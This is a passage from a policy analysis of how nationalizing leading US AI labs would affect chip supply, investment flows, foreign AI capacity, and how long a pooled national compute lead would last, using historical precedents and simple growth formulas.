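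The government was the only major buyer for just a couple of years, and chipmakers were free to sell to everyone else. Fairchild cut prices below cost to attract civilian customers. Production lines were also cheap enough that a company could build one without years of guaranteed orders. The precedent supports a state program that pays well and lets suppliers keep their other customers. It is weak evidence for how TSMC would respond if a government asked it to spend tens of billions of dollars on factories for one buyer.

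### Vaccines, with and without a guarantee

In 2020 the US government ordered 800 million doses of Covid vaccine from six companies, for more than $9 billion, before regulators had authorized any of the vaccines. Pfizer, for example, would receive $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if its vaccine worked. Companies expanded production while they were still testing their vaccines, and three of the six vaccines were in use by March 2021. Manufacturers worldwide made roughly 11 billion doses of Covid vaccine that year, about twice their normal annual output of all vaccines.

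Many governments, including the United States, placed such orders, so this was a success for purchase guarantees rather than for a single buyer. Prices also rose, with the US price of Pfizer's vaccine going from $19.50 a dose in 2020 to about $30 in 2022. Paying for factory capacity didn't ensure that the factory could use it. The US government gave Emergent BioSolutions a $628 million contract, mostly to reserve production space, but congressional investigators found that nearly 400 million doses were destroyed because of contamination and other quality problems.

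Pfizer's revenue from its COVID-19 vaccine fell from $37.8 billion in 2022 to $11.2 billion in 2023 as demand dropped. A chipmaker could face a similar fall if a national program ended after one very large training run, and it might still have most of a new factory to pay for.

US childhood vaccines are a better test of what happens when a dominant buyer holds prices down. By the early 2000s the federal government was buying more than half of them at a discount, and a 1993 law limited how fast the prices it paid for older vaccines could rise. In 1998 no company would supply the tetanus and diphtheria booster at the capped price. The number of companies making vaccines for the US market fell from 26 in 1967 to five by 2004. In 2001 and 2002 the country ran short of vaccines against eight of the eleven diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination.

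Low prices were only part of the cause. Lawsuits, mergers and stricter manufacturing rules also drove companies out. New vaccines, which the price cap didn't cover, attracted plenty of investment. So the buyer's size seems to have mattered less than whether the price gave companies a reason to build.

### How far US priority orders reach

Under the Defense Production Act, the US government could make Nvidia deliver finished chips to a national program first. Nvidia would have to pass the priority on to its American suppliers.

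The law can't make TSMC give Nvidia's chips priority over Apple's at a factory in Taiwan, or make SK Hynix do the same in South Korea. The United States has agreements with several allies, including South Korea since 2023, that let foreign companies volunteer to put American defense orders first. Most of these agreements create no legal duty, and a Korean company might have to break a take-or-pay contract to help.

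More chip production is becoming subject to US law. TSMC plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, where its second factory should begin production in the third quarter of 2027, according to TSMC's October earnings call. Samsung has started installing machines at its first factory in Taylor, Texas. But a priority order mainly changes who gets the chips. Companies would still have to decide whether to build more factories, and might prefer to build them abroad if the government often put its orders ahead of those from other customers.

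Washington could put more pressure on foreign chipmakers by withholding the American machines they use, but that would reduce output for everyone. In 2021 the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker by volume, complained that US priority orders were delaying filters and other supplies it needed. Similar delays at TSMC would hurt the national program as well as its rivals.

### Who else would still buy?

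A program that took over OpenAI and Anthropic would be a very large customer but far from the only one, since the two labs use 23 to 30 percent of the world's new AI computing capacity by the earlier estimate. If the state also took over xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta, its share might be about half, judging from Epoch AI's figures.

The state would come close to being a single buyer only if it also controlled what the hyperscalers purchase. Even then, neoclouds, foreign companies and foreign governments would buy chips. SK Hynix says that AI investment has spread from a few technology giants to ordinary businesses and national projects, according to Xinhua's *SK hynix smashes records in Q3 revenue, profit amid global AI boom* (2026).

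The chipmakers also have customers outside AI. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68 percent of TSMC's third-quarter revenue, and phones brought in 21 percent. Even if all of that 68 percent came from AI and the five leading labs used half of those chips, the labs would account for only about a third of TSMC's sales.

Memory makers might replace lost AI orders quickly, at lower prices. Samsung's average memory price in the first nine months of 2026 was about 270 percent higher than in 2025, and Wei says rising component costs are hurting consumer products. If prices fell, phone and computer makers would buy more. Those sales would keep memory factories busy but wouldn't add computing power for AI, and the lower prices would give memory makers less reason to build another factory.

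Demand from other customers would therefore limit both the damage if the state bought too little and the extra chips it could get by promising to buy more. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only about 5 to 9 percent a year and that the company expects supply to be even tighter in 2027. A purchase guarantee signed in 2027 could help pay for factories that open after 2030. Until then, the program could get more chips mainly by outbidding other customers or taking their place in the queue.

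## Where would private AI money go instead?

If the US government took over OpenAI and Anthropic, the money that would have built their data centers would still be available for other uses. By the earlier estimate, hyperscalers would have spent $200 to $330 billion building for the two labs in 2027. The table gives rough judgments of how much of that money could go to each of four destinations in the first year after a takeover that ended the labs' sales.

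| Destination | Possible amount in the first year | When new capacity would open | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign frontier labs | $10–30 billion | Late 2028 to 2030 | US chip licenses and slow construction |
| US companies that stay private | $50–150 billion | Some at once, most within three years | Fear of being taken over next |
| Suppliers and power companies serving the state | $20–50 billion | Mostly after 2028 | Long waits for factories and equipment |
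| Investments outside AI | All of it | Never | None |

### American companies that stay private

Google, Meta and xAI could put the most money to use soonest, because they already have sites, staff and customers. They could also raise it quickly, as Alphabet recently did by selling notes and shares. But when an investor buys existing Alphabet shares, the money goes to the previous owner. The purchase helps fund data centers only if it makes it easier for Alphabet to sell new shares.

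A government that wanted to nationalize only the leading labs would need a rule for choosing them. It could adapt a US export rule from January 2025, which covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The Trump administration withdrew that rule before its main obligations took effect. If a takeover law used a similar threshold, companies would have a reason to keep their training runs just below it.

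Staying below the limit would hurt a company less over time. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, after two years, a company that stayed at 10²⁶ operations could match a model that needs eight times as many today. Investors could still fund useful companies, but they would avoid the largest training runs and worry that the government might lower the limit.

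### Suppliers, power companies and the rest of the economy

A state program would need chips, turbines and transformers, so its suppliers could attract some of the investors who had left the labs. But the suppliers couldn't use the money quickly. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, is sold out through 2028, and buyers in North America wait more than two years on average for a large transformer.

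Power plants also cost far less than the data centers they serve. At roughly $2.5 billion per gigawatt, four gigawatts of new gas-fired plants would cost about $10 billion, while the data centers using that power would cost about $160 billion. Chipmakers could take more, since TSMC and Samsung would need about another $24 billion a year to raise their combined chip budgets by a fifth.

Investors have practically unlimited places to put their money outside AI. A fund can sell technology shares and buy government bonds in a day, and a hyperscaler can use its cash to buy back its own stock. Some of this money could still pay for chips. If the Treasury borrowed $250 billion for a national AI program, investors who had left the labs might buy the bonds.

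### What a company loses by building abroad

The most detailed public estimate comes from Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They modeled the same 100-megawatt data center, filled with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in ten countries. For each country they estimated construction costs, electricity, taxes and rental income over twelve years, plus the value of the business at the end. They assumed that income would be the same everywhere and the chips would be replaced every four years. They discounted future cash flows at about 6 percent a year after inflation, their estimate of a large technology company's cost of capital.

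The American site was worth about $10 billion after costs. The table shows how much of that value different setbacks would remove.

| Change at the American site | Value lost |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax breaks end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |

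Delay is expensive because the site could earn nearly $200 million a month when it first reached full capacity. Cheap land and labor matter less, since most of the budget goes to computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere.

Projects typically took 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The UAE site was worth 3.5 percent more than the American one. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

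These rankings are tentative. Outside the United States, the construction times rest on a few projects and the researchers' judgment. The value of speed is also uncertain. *The economics behind data center growth* (2025), from the consulting firm CRA, estimated that a hyperscaler would pay almost 25 percent more for energy to open a year sooner, while the Carnegie figures imply that it would accept an increase of more than 100 percent.

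The Carnegie model doesn't include the risk of a takeover, but its results suggest how much risk would push a company abroad. If the state seized a new site without compensation on the day it opened, the owner would lose the $10 billion and the roughly $4 billion spent building it. A 4 percent chance of such a seizure would cost as much as a one-year delay, enough to put the United States fifth. The chance would have to be about 6 percent to offset Germany's extra 18 months, and higher still to offset its more expensive electricity.

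Few owners would see that much risk if the state took only the labs and paid for them. They would have more reason to fear a fall in rents, and building abroad wouldn't protect them from that. In the model, a 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to a site's value, more than twice the UAE's advantage over the United States. A 5 percent fall would presumably reduce site values by a similar amount in Texas and Abu Dhabi.

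### AI capacity outside the United States

In 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing, China had 14 percent and the European Union less than 5 percent, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The table combines their figures with those in *Sovereign by necessity?* and, for Europe, McNeil's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

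| Place | Money | Capacity planned or in use | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | About $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024 | Campus of 5 gigawatts planned | US chip licenses, risk of war |
| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion planned | 2.2 gigawatts planned | US chip licenses |
| European Union | €10 billion of public money on offer, €20 billion hoped for from investors | Seven sites planned, each with at least 100,000 chips | Slow grid connections, electricity at up to two or three times US prices |
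| China | Over $150 billion of state support since 2014 | 14% of world AI computing | Too few advanced chips |

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, so even the Gulf's multiyear plans are modest by comparison. Europe's seven sites would have about 700,000 chips in total, not many more than the 550,000 at xAI's Colossus 2. Much of the money is also uncertain. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that funders had committed only about €1 billion.

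The Gulf states have money but are short of chips and power. A 5-gigawatt campus running constantly would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, more than 5 percent of the electricity the six Gulf monarchies generated in 2023. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a long war, with a one-year construction delay and expensive insurance, would leave a UAE site worth 7.8 percent less than an American one.

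Among allied countries in Asia, Japan comes closest to matching the UAE's spending. Together, the two account for over two thirds of the national AI investment that governments have disclosed. Japan is mainly paying for computing and models to fall back on if it loses access to foreign ones. South Korea, despite its memory industry, had no publicly known large AI data center in operation in June 2026. India offers foreign data-center operators a 20-year tax holiday, though a grid-connected site there takes about 39 months to open.

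### What stops chips, money and staff from moving

Foreign labs need American chips, and Washington can refuse to license their export. The UAE had to accept limits on its cooperation with China to get the chips. If the US government wanted more chips for its own program, a foreign lab with $30 billion to spend might find little to buy. China can't fill the gap, because Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect its production of AI chips in 2026 to be only 1 to 2 percent of America's.

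Investors could move money to most other countries more easily than to China. Since January 2025, US rules have barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that train AI models using more than a set amount of computing power. The European Union, Canada, Japan and Australia screen foreign investments, which can slow joint projects.

Researchers can change countries faster than anyone can build a data center. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an 89 percent drop since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States. The June 2026 order against Anthropic at first covered the company's own foreign employees, and the government exempted them only two weeks later. If a nationalized lab required security clearances, many foreign researchers would have to leave. Foreign labs that hired them would gain experience that is hard to buy, although the researchers couldn't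 legally take the models.

### Did the 2026 controls change other countries' plans?

Foreign governments responded to the order by talking much more about building their own AI. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, Kerry (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, called the order "another wake-up call". Kerry counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 projects to build AI under national control.

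Those totals don't measure the effect of the order, because many of the projects predate it. The European Commission had received 76 proposals for its large AI sites by June 2025, a year before the order. The order may have added urgency, since the Commission opened formal bidding seven weeks later, but it didn't start the plan. Much of the spending also strengthens ties with American companies. About 70 percent of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American.

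Some governments have tried to secure access to American models instead of replacing them. At the G7 summit in June, they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for the most advanced AI, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* considers full independence unachievable for Europe and expects European governments to use their own systems for national security while businesses keep buying American ones. France's domestic intelligence agency, for instance, is replacing Palantir's software with a French product.

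Chinese models that anyone can download offer another way to avoid American control. But The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* reports a Chinese proposal to keep the most sensitive models in China. A country that has already downloaded a model can keep running it but might not get the next version.

Past disputes suggest that other countries might build their own alternatives or keep relying on American companies. The United States could deny other countries its GPS satellite navigation in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. After Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about US surveillance, European governments promised alternatives to American cloud companies, but in 2026 the five largest cloud providers in the EU were still all American. AI looks more like cloud computing, where a country has to keep spending to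 stay competitive, than satellite navigation, where a system only has to work. But nationalization would alarm other governments far more than an order that lasted 19 days, and they might spend much more in response.

### Would the computing still exist, and could the US program use it?

The effect on world computing capacity could be small even if the US program lost a great deal. Suppose a takeover freed $250 billion that would have built about six gigawatts of data centers for OpenAI and Anthropic. If other American companies invested $100 billion of it in data centers, foreign companies invested $25 billion, and the rest left AI, the world would still get about half of the planned capacity, though none of it would automatically go to the US program. If the Treasury then borrowed the $125 billion that had left AI and spent it on data centers, the world total would return to about six gigawatts,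 of which the program would own about three.

Chip supply makes this difference larger in the next few years. Factories already built or under construction will supply most of the chips, and foreign buyers could take any that American companies no longer wanted. The world's computing capacity would then keep growing at nearly the same rate, with more of it outside the United States.

The program's access to those chips would depend on who owned them and where they were. The US government could give its own orders priority at an American company's data center in Virginia. At a Finnish company's site in Finland, it would have to rent capacity like any other customer, and Finland could restrict what it did there. If Microsoft owned the Finnish site, the US would have power over the company, but Finland could still restrict what happened at the site. Renting might be enough for routine work,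 but if spying were a concern, the program would be unlikely to train its most secret models abroad.

The US government could keep more chips at home by refusing export licenses. The program would then compete with fewer buyers, but chipmakers would also have fewer customers and so less reason to build new factories. This could help the program in 2028 but leave everyone, including the program, with fewer chips in 2032.

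## Would the gain from pooling outlast the loss of investment?

Pooling the labs' chips would give a national program more computing power on its first day than any single lab had, but a loss of investment would then slow its growth. If the program kept adding chips almost as fast as the labs do now, it could have more computing power for years than the best private lab would have had without nationalization. If it added none, it would lose that lead in about a year or less.

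### How large could a national project be?

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that a US national project could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That is 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4, and about two years ahead of the existing trend.

One way to estimate how large a training run a single national project could do is to start from spending on past projects. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak, or about $122 billion a year today. NASA's whole budget at the height of Apollo, roughly twice what Apollo itself cost, was 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. Three years at the higher rate would buy enough chips for a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Another way is to extend the trend in Nvidia's sales and assume that one project gets most of the AI chips in the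 United States, which gives 27 million H100-equivalents and a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

Such a run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, less than the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired plants already planned for 2027. Berg and Ho also suggested requisitioning power from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act. The act no longer allows that, but the government could still give priority to the project's orders for turbines and transformers.

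Pooling would help even without extra money or electricity. Berg and Ho estimated that it would give the largest project 4 to 5 times as much compute and bring larger training runs forward by about a year.

The estimate assumes "ample investment and political support", so it can't show whether a takeover would drive investors away. Private spending has also outgrown the estimate's $244 billion benchmark, which is based on NASA's budget. The four largest hyperscalers planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). The benchmark is about 60 percent of the 2025 figure but only a third of the 2026 one, so a program of that size would add a lot to private spending but could not fully replace it.

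### How much would pooling add?

The gain from pooling depends on which labs the state takes over. The table uses Epoch AI's median estimates of each lab's computing power at the end of 2025, when OpenAI had the most.

| Labs pooled | H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI alone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2.9 million | 1.7 times |
| Those two and xAI | 3.5 million | 2.0 times |
| All of those, Google DeepMind and Meta's lab | 6.1 million | 3.5 times |

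The last row is a little below Berg and Ho's range, though the estimate for DeepMind alone could be off by several hundred thousand chips either way. Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI, so pooling their computing would now come closer to doubling what the larger one has. Moving chips from serving customers to training could add to any of these gains.

Pooling might increase the compute available for a single training run by less than it increases total compute, because the chips are spread over many sites. The Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, had about 700,000 H100-equivalents when Epoch AI listed it as the largest known AI data center. That is about a ninth of what the five labs had at the end of 2025. Experiments and reinforcement learning can use scattered chips more easily than one huge run can.

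### The break-even time

Suppose the best private lab would have multiplied its computing by *a* each year. A takeover multiplies that lab's computing by *G* at once, and the program then grows by a factor of *b* each year. After *t* years the program has *G* × *bᵗ* units of computing for each unit the lab started with, and the lab would have had *aᵗ*. Setting the two equal gives the time at which the program loses its lead:

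**t = ln G / ln(a/b)**

With *G* = 4.5, the middle of Berg and Ho's range, and *a* = 4, OpenAI's recent pace, the lead lasts 5.2 years if the program's computing triples each year. It lasts 2.2 years if the computing doubles and 1.1 years if it stops growing. Smaller pools lose their lead sooner:

| One-time gain | Program triples each year | Program doubles each year | Program stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
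| 4.5 times | 5.2 years | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 3.5 times | 4.4 years | 1.8 years | 11 months |
| 2 times | 2.4 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| 1.7 times | 1.8 years | 9 months | 5 months |

The program's lead in total computing used could last longer than its lead in chips. With a 4.5-fold gain and a yearly doubling, the private lab would match the program's chip count after 2.2 years, but would need three years to match its total use since the takeover. Total use may matter more for research, which builds on earlier experiments.

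Chips already on order would also extend the lead. If the program grew at the old pace for its first year before slowing, the lead would last one year longer. For example, lenders have committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips for Anthropic, and Epoch AI expects them to release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year as the equipment arrives. But if fear of a takeover had already left the labs with 20 percent less computing than they would otherwise have had, the gain would fall from 4.5-fold to 3.6-fold, and the lead would shrink from 2.2 years to 1.8.

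### From spending to growth

A stock of chips that triples in a year gains two new chips for every one it started with. Halve the purchases and it gains only one, so it doubles instead. In general, if a takeover removes a fraction *x* of purchases,

b = 1 + (1 − x)(a − 1).

This ignores chips that wear out, which is reasonable while growth is fast. AI chips typically last three to six years, according to Epoch AI, and the last two years' shipments make up most of the world's stock. A program that bought no new chips could therefore keep most of its capacity for several years.

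The formula gives growth in the first year only. Growth in later years depends on whether spending stays a fixed fraction below its old path or falls further behind. If purchases are always half of what they would have been, a stock of compute that would have grown from 1 to 3, 9 and 27 in successive years grows to 2, 5 and 14 instead. It doubles in the first year but grows 2.8-fold in the third, and it never falls below half of its original path.

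A steady cut in purchases therefore ends the program's lead only if it exceeds 1 − 1/*G*. This threshold is 78 percent for a 4.5-fold gain and 50 percent for a twofold gain. The earlier estimates of lost hyperscaler spending range from zero to 40 percent, below both thresholds.

But those estimates cover what cloud companies build for all their customers, and the program's growth depends on what it can pay for. If the state ended the labs' sales and ordered nothing, the cloud companies could rent their new data centers to other customers while the program's growth dropped to zero.

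A flat budget would be more damaging than a steady percentage cut. Suppose the program's computing tripled in the year before the takeover, Congress then held spending at that year's level, and each dollar bought 30 percent more computing every year. The program's computing would grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. A private lab that quadrupled its computing every year would erase even a 4.5-fold gain from pooling in a little under two years.

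### What public money would buy

Public purchases enter the formula in the same way as private ones, because a chip adds the same capacity whoever pays for it. A gigawatt of AI data center costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at about 11 gigawatts together by the end of 2026. When OpenAI tripled its power capacity, its computing quadrupled, so each new gigawatt held about 1.5 times as much computing as an existing one. For total spending of *S* billion dollars, private and public together, growth in the first year is roughly

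b = 1 + 1.5 × S/(38 × 11).

The table applies this to a program that takes over those two labs and starts with a twofold gain. It assumes the program keeps up the same growth in later years.

| Spending in the first year | Growth in computing | How long the lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 6 months |
| $122 billion (the Manhattan Project's share of GDP) | 1.4 times | 8 months |
| $244 billion (NASA's share during Apollo) | 1.9 times | 11 months |
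| $560 billion | 3 times | 2.4 years |
| $840 billion | 4 times | Indefinitely |

Keeping up the same growth would cost more each year. Doubling the two labs' computing would cost about $280 billion the first time. Doubling it again would cost about $430 billion, even with chips that gave 30 percent more computing per dollar.

Public money would add less if it drove out private money. If $244 billion from Congress led investors to withdraw $100 billion they would otherwise have spent on the program, computing would grow 1.5-fold rather than 1.9-fold. But a program that kept selling its models could pay for part of the growth with the revenue, as the labs do now.

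### What if private growth slows anyway?

OpenAI and Anthropic probably can't keep quadrupling their computing, with or without a takeover. Quadrupling it again in 2027 would cost about $840 billion by the same arithmetic, while the four largest hyperscalers will probably spend about $1 trillion on all their customers and businesses. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI itself expects only "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its computing would grow a little less than threefold that year.

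Compute growth has already slowed across the industry. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and now grows about 2.5-fold a year. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips.

The pooled lead would last longer if private computing grew more slowly, because nationalizing the labs would give up less growth. If private labs only tripled their computing each year, a program that began with a 4.5-fold gain and doubled its computing each year would stay ahead for 3.7 years instead of 2.2.

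That holds only if whatever slows the labs doesn't also slow the state program. Public money could help if the cause were cautious investors. But if chips and power connections were scarce, the program would face the same shortage. Suppose private growth fell from fourfold to threefold and the program's fell in proportion, from twofold to 1.5-fold. The ratio *a*/*b* would still be 2, and the lead would again last 2.2 years.

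A large program would also reach the limits of supply sooner than a single lab. Suppose the five leading labs have 40 percent of the world's AI computing. If a program combining them quadrupled its computing each year while the world's stock tripled, it would have 53 percent after one year, 71 percent after two and 95 percent after three. There would then be few chips left to take from other users.

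Without a takeover, private labs might still get part of the gain from moving chips away from customers. Epoch AI thinks they could keep enlarging their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips, even if total computing grew more slowly.

### What slower computing does to the models

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives one way to translate computing power into AI ability. It measures ability by the time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months.

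In their model, the time horizon depends on training computing *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, *A*. Better algorithms come from experiments, which use computing *E*. Over time this gives

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E,

where λ measures how much experiments help and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth here means the logarithmic rate, so going from fourfold to twofold a year cuts it in half. Less computing slows progress twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer discoveries about how to train. If *C* and *E* grow together, halving their growth halves the growth of the time horizon.

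If the seven-month doubling goes with fourfold annual growth in computing, a program that only doubled its computing each year would need 14 months to double the time horizon, and one that tripled it would need about nine. By the same arithmetic, the one-time 4.5-fold increase from pooling equals about 13 months of the old trend, so the program could eventually handle tasks about 3.6 times as long.

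The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that a single straight line relating the logarithm of computing to the logarithm of time horizon fit both well. But two families are too few to be decisive, and the trend leveled off somewhat for the largest language models. In a version of the model that adds human researchers, a slowdown in computing does less harm if the research staff keeps growing, so a nationalized lab that lost staff as well as chips would do worse than one that lost only chips.

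The model also excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. If one is possible, a program might benefit far more from a brief lead than these figures suggest.

### Would a short lead be enough?

A state that wanted one particular capability might not care that private labs would have overtaken its program later. In the example of a 4.5-fold gain followed by yearly doubling, the program reaches ten times the computing that the largest lab has today in 14 months, while a private lab takes 20. Reaching a hundred times takes the program 4.5 years and the lab 3.3. The program is faster for any goal that needs less than about 20 times today's computing, or less than 4.5 times if its growth stops after the initial gain.

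Nobody knows how much computing a decisive capability would need, so a government that gave up growth for an early lead would be betting that the amount is small. Investors who expected such a bet would also have reason to stop building before the takeover.

The outcome also depends on how fast any remaining private competitor grows. If the state took OpenAI and Anthropic but left DeepMind private, the program would start with about 1.9 times DeepMind's computing, based on figures for the end of 2025. If DeepMind then quadrupled its computing each year while the program doubled its own, DeepMind would overtake the program in 11 months. Customers who had lost Claude and ChatGPT might help pay for DeepMind's growth.

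China would take longer to catch up. About 10 percent of the AI computing sold since 2022 has gone there, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A pool of all five American labs, with about 40 percent of the world's computing, would have roughly four times as much. Even if China put every chip into one project and tripled its computing each year while the American program doubled, China would need more than three years to catch up. A government concerned mainly with China could therefore accept a larger loss of investment, but it would also have less need to pool.

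### Would one project use the chips as well?

The formula assumes that the program gets as much progress from each chip as the labs did. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, gives reasons to doubt this. It considers what would happen if the United States merged its efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Pooled computing would speed the project up, but more bureaucracy and less innovation might slow it down. China might respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal American models, or even blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Forethought can't tell which effects would be larger.

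A larger lead could also make it safer for the United States to go slowly at a dangerous moment. But Forethought points out that a government that had merged the labs to beat China might find it politically harder to pause.

In the comments on an online forum version of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, one commenter, whom another reader identified as John Wentworth, wrote that centralization would "likely massively slow down" progress. When someone asked whether this had happened to the atomic bomb, the commenter replied that almost nobody in the West had been working on a bomb before the Manhattan Project, so there had been nothing to centralize. The commenter thought nuclear fusion was a better comparison, because many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s until supporters of one large design, the tokamak, won most of the funding and progress slowed.

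Another reader replied that fusion had needed better magnets, materials and electronics, and that fusion's difficulty probably caused the centralization. A third objected that about half of the new private fusion companies use other designs from the 1960s, which researchers could have developed further much earlier. The exchange doesn't settle what held fusion back, but AI today is closer to fusion in the 1960s than to the bomb in 1942, because several well-funded groups are already competing.

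Another commenter argued that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data, failed training runs and research priorities. In this commenter's view, at least one of several competing labs would probably make most of those decisions well, while a single project might be badly run. One of the essay's authors tentatively agreed that merging the labs was more likely to slow progress, but could imagine changing that view if the pooled computing were large enough.

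Poor management would shorten the lead much as a smaller pool would. If the program got half as much progress from each chip, a 4.5-fold gain would have the effect of a 2.25-fold one, and with yearly doubling the lead would last 14 months instead of 26. If it got less than 22 percent as much, it would be behind from the start.

One commenter thought a single project might speed up progress by freeing more money for chips. With no American rival, it could pay its researchers less and charge far more than its models cost to run. One of the essay's authors replied that it could charge such prices by selling weaker models and keeping the best for itself. But the project would need customers with no good alternative, and open-weight models only a few months behind would limit what it could charge.

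Forethought also suggests a design that would protect more of the revenue. The central project would only train and safety-test the basic models, then share slightly older ones with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Those companies would still have reason to pay for the chips needed to run the models for customers. The state would have to fund the training itself or charge the companies enough to cover it.
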